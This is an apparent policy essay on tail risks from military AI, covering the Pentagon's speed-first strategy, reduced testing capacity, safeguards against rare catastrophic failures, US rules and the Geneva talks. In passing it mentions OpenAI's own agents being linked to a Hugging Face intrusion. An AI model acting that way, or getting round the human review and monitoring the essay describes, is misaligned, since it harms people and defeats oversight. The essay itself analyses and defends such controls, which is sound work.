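On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the department's newer name. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He made delivery of new models within 30 days a main criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing, as possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

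The strategy never defines "imperfect alignment". CNAS takes it to mean misalignment in AI systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* quotes a speech that month in which Hegseth used nearly the same phrase just after complaining about slow committees, so he may also have meant imperfect agreement between offices. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy's AI strategy repeats the comparison, which The Decoder interprets as a statement about AI systems.

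A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave assurance more prominence by making it one of four main aims. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum didn't name an office to do the work or provide money for it, and kept the deadline of about a month for new models.

#### Cuts to the testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning rifles in Vietnam, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The testing office covers all major weapons, so its troubles are relevant to AI, though not mainly about it.

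In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found that some of its work was redundant, wasn't required by law and slowed the fielding of the best systems. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94 before the cut, so the order removed about half. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, including any vacancies, and found that they fell from 126 to 30.

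The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. The reorganisation closed the directorate whose work included emerging technologies, but added units for cyber and space. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programs to oversee, some in fields they didn't know well.

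GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of programs that use a faster route to fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programs. Its staff warned that the armed services might use the faster route to avoid legally required tests. GAO found a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults, but it did not identify a case of this happening.

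#### Ten AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance. Six of the ten said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations. A team that has found no risks may not have looked, so this isn't necessarily bad news. Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ.

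Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about all 300. GAO did not choose them at random, and some were at an early stage. Even in a random sample, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The principles are also guidance, not binding rules.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April. The department agreed to deal with the shortage, though officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

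#### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The command doesn't exist yet, and creating it requires legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

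The command's approved mission is to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. The quoted part doesn't mention testing, but a one-page schedule probably wouldn't include testing rules. A single headquarters could apply the same standards to every service's drones and collect reports of their failures in one place. But it could also put the same flawed model in all of them by the command's first deadline.

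### Pressure in use

Once a system is in service, pressure can weaken control without any change to the software. Officers can give the system more data, let it take more steps without approval or spend less time reviewing each recommendation.

The January strategy encourages wider access by letting the chief digital and AI office release any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The strategy doesn't specify which of those steps would need a person's approval.

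Hegseth also ordered officials to base future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and how much it affects missions. This gives program managers a reason to increase use, and less reason to advise a unit to pause a doubtful system for a month. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review. That could leave staff with fewer chances to practise working without AI, making a faulty system harder to switch off.

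Higher tempo affects review more directly, by leaving less time for each target. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a book on Project Maven, write that the program can now process 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, twenty reviewers working around the clock would have less than six minutes per target, compared with almost half an hour at 1,000 a day. The 5,000 figure describes the program's capacity and doesn't show that reviewers have ever faced that many targets in a day.

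Monitoring could reveal when wider access or shorter review was causing errors. But three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of those projects may not have reached that stage of planning.

### Pressure after a failure

Armed forces have good reason to hide some AI failures. An enemy who learns that a model mistakes a certain decoy for a launcher will build more of those decoys. But secrecy also protects careers and budgets, and it can keep other units that use the same model from learning about the failure.

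In the Second World War, American submarines carried Mark 14 torpedoes that ran too deep, and many exploded early or not at all. The Navy had done very little live testing of the torpedo's secret magnetic detonator before the war. Its weapons bureau at first blamed the crews, and the Navy took almost two years to correct all the faults, even though the torpedoes failed often, in front of trained witnesses who complained loudly. A fault that appeared once in 100,000 uses would be much easier to blame on an operator.

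By 31 July 2026 the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. They argue in a letter that the law requires an unclassified version and that Congress always meant the public to see it. Both are Democrats who oppose the cuts. Still, protecting secrets is a weak reason for withdrawing these reports, since officials had already cleared them for release.

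Learning inside the department has also suffered. After the May 2025 order ended contractor support, the testing office's staff lost access to its central store of test data for about two months, according to the same letter. A council where different parts of the department shared problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had difficulties during that period that more cooperation could have eased.

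In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO recommended that the department require staff to collect lessons from those purchases systematically. The recommendation doesn't address accidents, but an agency that doesn't record why a contract went wrong may also struggle to trace a near miss to the model version that caused it.

### The case for faster fielding

Delaying military AI for more testing can also lead to deaths, because software that is better at identifying people and buildings could prevent some mistaken strikes. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. About a minute before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match.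 A simple program could have compared the coordinates almost instantly. In Kabul in August 2021, American analysts watched an aid worker's car for hours, mistook him for a terrorist and approved a strike that killed ten civilians.

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that the department should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He would rather buy some systems that disappoint than leave troops without ones they need. Several critics of his methods accept part of this argument. Kane and Chaudhry say that many of the barriers the department removed should have gone long ago, and CNAS calls the urgency of recent policy appropriate. If testing takes years, a model will be obsolete before it is certified.

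Losing a war can also be a catastrophe, and an armed force that falls behind may invite an attack that a stronger one would have deterred. Suppose a year of extra testing raises the chance of a war that kills a million people by one in 10,000, which adds 100 expected deaths. If the testing also lowers the chance of an AI failure that kills ten million people by one in 100,000, it prevents 100 expected deaths, and the two effects cancel out. Nobody can measure either probability well enough for this calculation to settle whether the extra testing is worthwhile. People who favour speed because they think military weakness is the larger danger are also taking tail risk into account.

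Commanders also have a strong reason to reject unreliable weapons, because their own troops may die when one fails. This is a good safeguard against faults they can see, but a poor one against rare faults. An officer who uses a system 100 times a day for a year will use it 36,500 times. If it fails seriously once in 100,000 uses on average, the officer has a 69 percent chance of seeing no serious failure that year, in which case they will probably recommend the system to others.

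The Kunduz case also shows the danger of haste, because the gunship had taken off early, without the list of protected sites on board. A program that checks coordinates against such a list is narrow, easy to test and unlikely to start a war, so there is little reason to delay it for long. A general model that advises on how to respond to a nuclear-armed rival can do far more damage, and everyday mistakes would give its users much less warning. The public strategy sets the same 30-day goal for both kinds of work whenever they rely on a new frontier model.

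## Which safeguards suit rare and severe failures

An AI failure becomes a catastrophe in four steps. It begins (onset), it reaches other people and systems (spread), somebody with authority accepts the result (human acceptance), and this leads to an action nobody can undo (irreversible action). In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot's wrong answer was the onset, and the formatted report spread it. Commanders accepted the report, but officials called off the boarding before anyone did something irreversible.

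Measures to prevent a failure from starting work best on faults engineers already know about, while measures at the later steps can work whatever the cause. An officer who needs a second source before attacking may catch a hallucination, a faulty chip or an enemy's trick without knowing which it was. This is especially useful against rare failures, because nobody can list them all in advance. But the later steps leave the least time to act, so an armed force can't rely on them alone.

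### Limits on area, duration and targets

A commander can limit where a weapon goes, how long it stays there and what it may attack. Tighter limits mean fewer unexpected things can happen during the mission. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a valley at random, once every ten hours on average. A munition that searches the valley for three hours has a 26 percent chance of meeting at least one, compared with 3 percent for one that searches for 20 minutes. Limiting a weapon's range also limits the area it can harm. A drone that can fly 20 kilometres from its launcher can reach about 1,257 square kilometres, and halving its range cuts that to 314.

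Some limits hold even when the software is badly wrong. A drone with fuel for 20 minutes comes down after 20 minutes. A rule that the drone may attack only radars is weaker, because it works only if the software can recognise a radar.

The military objection to limiting a munition's flight time and area is that it can't wait for an enemy to appear, and an enemy who learns the limits can stay outside them. The limits are often still justified near a city or a border. They do little to make decision-support systems safer, since advice about one valley can influence decisions about a whole war.

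### A gap before irreversible actions

An armed force can arrange its systems so that no model's output directly causes an irreversible act. American nuclear forces have long used this principle. Two people must act together to launch a missile, and many weapons stay locked until the crew enters a code from higher command.

The Department of Defense now applies a similar rule to programming. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI changes to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help investigators trace a fault.

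The gap is useful only if it contains a real check, and a hurried reviewer may approve whatever appears on the screen. A simple program can do some of the checks, such as the coordinate check that might have saved the hospital in Kunduz.

The main objection to the gap is that it takes time. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing current practice. Speed is a strong argument against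 the gap when a ship's gun faces a missile, but a much weaker one for an attack on another country's power grid, where a ten-minute delay usually does little harm and a mistake could start a war.

### Independent confirmation

People often multiply the failure rates of two barriers, but this is correct only if the barriers fail independently. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

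Suppose each of two barriers fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a forged satellite image that both rely on, that cause alone defeats both barriers one time in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers both fail | Three barriers all fail |
|---|---|---|
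| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One tenth | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| Half | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A third barrier makes a hundredfold difference in the top row and almost none in the others. An armed force with two barriers should therefore usually try to remove what they have in common before adding a third.

Testing two barriers separately can't show that they fail independently. By the rule of three, 300 trials of each without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in 100 per barrier. To support a joint failure rate of at most one in 10,000 without assuming independence, testers would need 30,000 trials of both barriers together in which at least one always worked.

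Confirmation is strongest when it comes from a different sensor and reaches the commander by a different route. In the Chinese ship's case, officials could have asked a port authority for the cargo records. A second report based on the same intercept would not have confirmed anything.

Requiring confirmation also delays or blocks correct warnings. If each of two sensors misses one real attack in 100, and their misses are independent, requiring both to agree means missing almost two in 100. An air-defence crew might reasonably reject such a rule. It suits nuclear retaliation much better, because a government with submarines at sea can still respond after a missed warning.

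#### Models from different developers

Using models from several developers mainly limits how far a fault spreads, because a fault in one model then affects only the headquarters that use it. A second model can also check the first, to the extent that they make different mistakes.

An armed force can measure how much a second model helps by running both models on the same cases. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about one case, so the second model would catch about 99 percent of the first one's errors. If both are wrong in 40 cases, the second catches only 60 percent, which is still useful. The measured overlap applies only to similar cases, and an enemy will look for inputs that fool both models.

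Using several models instead of one raises the cost of testing and security, and staff have to decide what to do when the models' outputs conflict. It is often sensible to send those cases to a person with time to investigate.

### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

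The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

A military system for reporting failures would need an office outside the chain of command that could warn every unit using the same model, so that the next failure could be stopped as it begins. In the worked example, a system with 3.65 serious failures a year causes a catastrophe about once in 274 years, so nearly all the evidence about that risk has to come from near misses. If units reported only one failure in ten, the office would hear of about one every three years. Protecting the people who report is therefore especially important.

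The obvious objection to incident reporting is the need for secrecy. A classified system could address this, though fewer people would learn from the reports. A more basic problem is that people can report only what they notice, and a wrong recommendation is much easier to overlook than a near crash. Commanders also shouldn't treat a low number of reports as proof of safety, because units would soon learn to send fewer.

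### Practising without the software

Regular practice without AI limits the spread of a failure, because commanders are more likely to switch off a system they distrust if their staff can work without it. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation.

A headquarters could spend one day a month working without its AI software and count how many targets it assesses and how many errors it makes. The results would show what the headquarters would lose in a shutdown. But practice days take time from other training, and people can never match the software's speed. An armed force that builds its plan around thousands of targets a day would have to change the plan as well as switch off the software. The exercises should therefore include senior commanders, who would have to decide which operations to drop.

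### American rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires rigorous hardware and software checks, realistic tests, and training and procedures for users. According to DoD ManTech, some weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. These measures mostly aim to prevent failures from starting.

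The directive restricts less than people often assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and that it exempted cyber weapons. It also applies only to the Department of Defense, not to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, according to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

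Decision support is the larger gap for tail risk. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so Maven can propose thousands of targets without the senior review that a new autonomous munition might need. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to extend the directive to these systems, make a named person accountable for each engagement, require careful human review of every target at every stage, preserve the model's written reasoning and conduct a legal review of the software.

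Records of the model's reasoning would help investigators, though the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. Reviewing every target at every stage is harder. With 5,000 targets a day and three stages, that would require 15,000 reviews a day, and commanders would object to the extra staff or the slower pace. The rule could instead require the most thorough review for targets where a mistake might cause a war, such as those near a nuclear-armed state's forces.

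#### The revision due in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text seems to have appeared publicly by late November. An annual review makes sense when suppliers replace their models every few months.

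Observers disagree about what the memorandum means. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration becoming more careful. Both have a point, since the memorandum's main aims include adoption and assurance. The new directive will be better evidence, especially if it covers decision support.

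A separate memorandum on defences against drones shows how the department may try to combine speed and safety. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement as reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The armed services must not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids needless reviews of a machine that stays the same. How well the rule works for a trained model depends largely on whether officials count an update or a new data feed as a material change.

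#### Congress

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to set up a team that assesses AI models and writes a standard assessment framework, due in mid-2027. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before then. The framework could help units avoid a bad model, but it may miss faults that depend on local data and instructions. Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials to study where advanced AI is heading and how the department should govern it. The committee can only help if its advice leads to rules and budgets.

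In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill on companies that supply frontier models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill was still a proposal on 8 October.

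The bill would bring warnings much sooner than the median of 70 days in Manifold's list of incidents. But the reporting period starts only once a company recognises a problem. OpenAI did not understand the warning signs that one of its teams saw in May, so a seven-day deadline might not have produced a report until July.

Suppliers may object that reporting to their customer could lose them contracts, or worse, after what happened to Anthropic. The bill also covers only what companies know about their models, so it probably wouldn't have produced a report about the Chinese ship, because that mistake came to light inside the armed forces. The department would still need its own system for near misses.

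### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one can block a rule. They held a review conference in Geneva that began on 16 November 2026 and finished early on 21 November.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to begin negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The conference agreed only that government experts would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews reports that the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

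In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that at about two in the morning, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone from the text. Løvold, who works for a group that supports a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. However, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately delayed the talks while the US delegation looked for a compromise.

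Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the American government mostly prefers each country to set its own controls under existing humanitarian law. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 100 countries pressed for new law, and that China and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. It lists France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but Bot Mutiny includes both in a group of 50 that had called for a negotiating mandate in October. They may have wanted negotiations without committing to a binding result, or one of these second-hand accounts may be wrong.

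The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons comes closer to addressing tail risk than any other proposal in Geneva, but it would be difficult to write. Any trained model may have rare failures that testing can't rule out, so negotiators would have to decide how much unpredictability is too much. Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate would be easier to define.

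A treaty on autonomous weapons may leave out decision support, as the American directive does. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates at a September meeting removed a draft's requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike.

The strongest objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that the countries with the most advanced weapons may refuse to join. Campaigners reply that rules can still be worthwhile without them. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, Russia and China did not. However, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave that treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, and most nuclear-armed states might never sign it.

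### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026 the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could stop a failure from escalating into a conflict between the two governments. If American drones malfunctioned near Taiwan, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

To use a hotline between governments, the caller first has to know that something has gone wrong. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until nine days after it began, and a military crisis may allow only minutes. The other government then has to answer and believe the explanation. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might also claim that a deliberate attack was a software fault.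 The hotline will be more credible if both sides use it for minor incidents first, when neither has much reason to lie.

### Why compliance is hard to verify in software

Inspectors can check many nuclear agreements by measuring physical objects. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Both sides could agree in advance on what a reading meant.

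An inspector could compute a digital fingerprint of an approved model and compare it with the files on a particular computer. But a match would not stop the operator from later loading another version or changing the model's instructions, data or permissions.

Even full access would not solve the problem, because nobody can yet interpret a frontier model's internal numbers. Researchers are trying to translate them into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods can't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. Governments are also unlikely to grant full access, since it would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.

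Physical limits are easier to verify than a rule that "a human must decide." Inspectors could measure a drone's fuel tank, count launchers or confirm that a missile needs a person to turn a key. It is harder to establish whether an officer had time to think before deciding, even with proof that the officer was present. Governments could therefore write agreements around physical features first.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may not be ready for binding limits and could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Governments might exchange test methods or give notice of exercises with autonomous systems. The main objection is that a government can share harmless information and hide what matters. But advance notice of an exercise can prevent a false alarm even if it reveals nothing about the software.

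### Tail risks that remain

Even if every system works as intended, one side may start a war because it fears losing its missiles to a fast first strike. None of these safeguards would prevent that, because there would be no error for a second source to correct or a near-miss report to describe. Only changes to the forces themselves would help, such as weapons that can survive a first strike or an agreement not to deploy the weapons that cause the fear.

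A country can take every precaution and still suffer from a rival's failure. The American armed forces could test their warning systems for years and practise operating without them every month, but a rival's faulty model could still falsely report an American attack. The incident channel might help if there were time to use it. Secrecy prevents the United States from inspecting the rival's system, and no treaty now gives it the right to do so.

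Some failures may appear only in a major war. Peacetime reports would contain no near misses of that kind, exercise planners could only guess at the conditions, and safeguards that had seemed independent might fail together. Leaders who believed they were losing could also deliberately remove the remaining limits, since area restrictions, human approval and delays before irreversible acts all depend on someone choosing to keep them.
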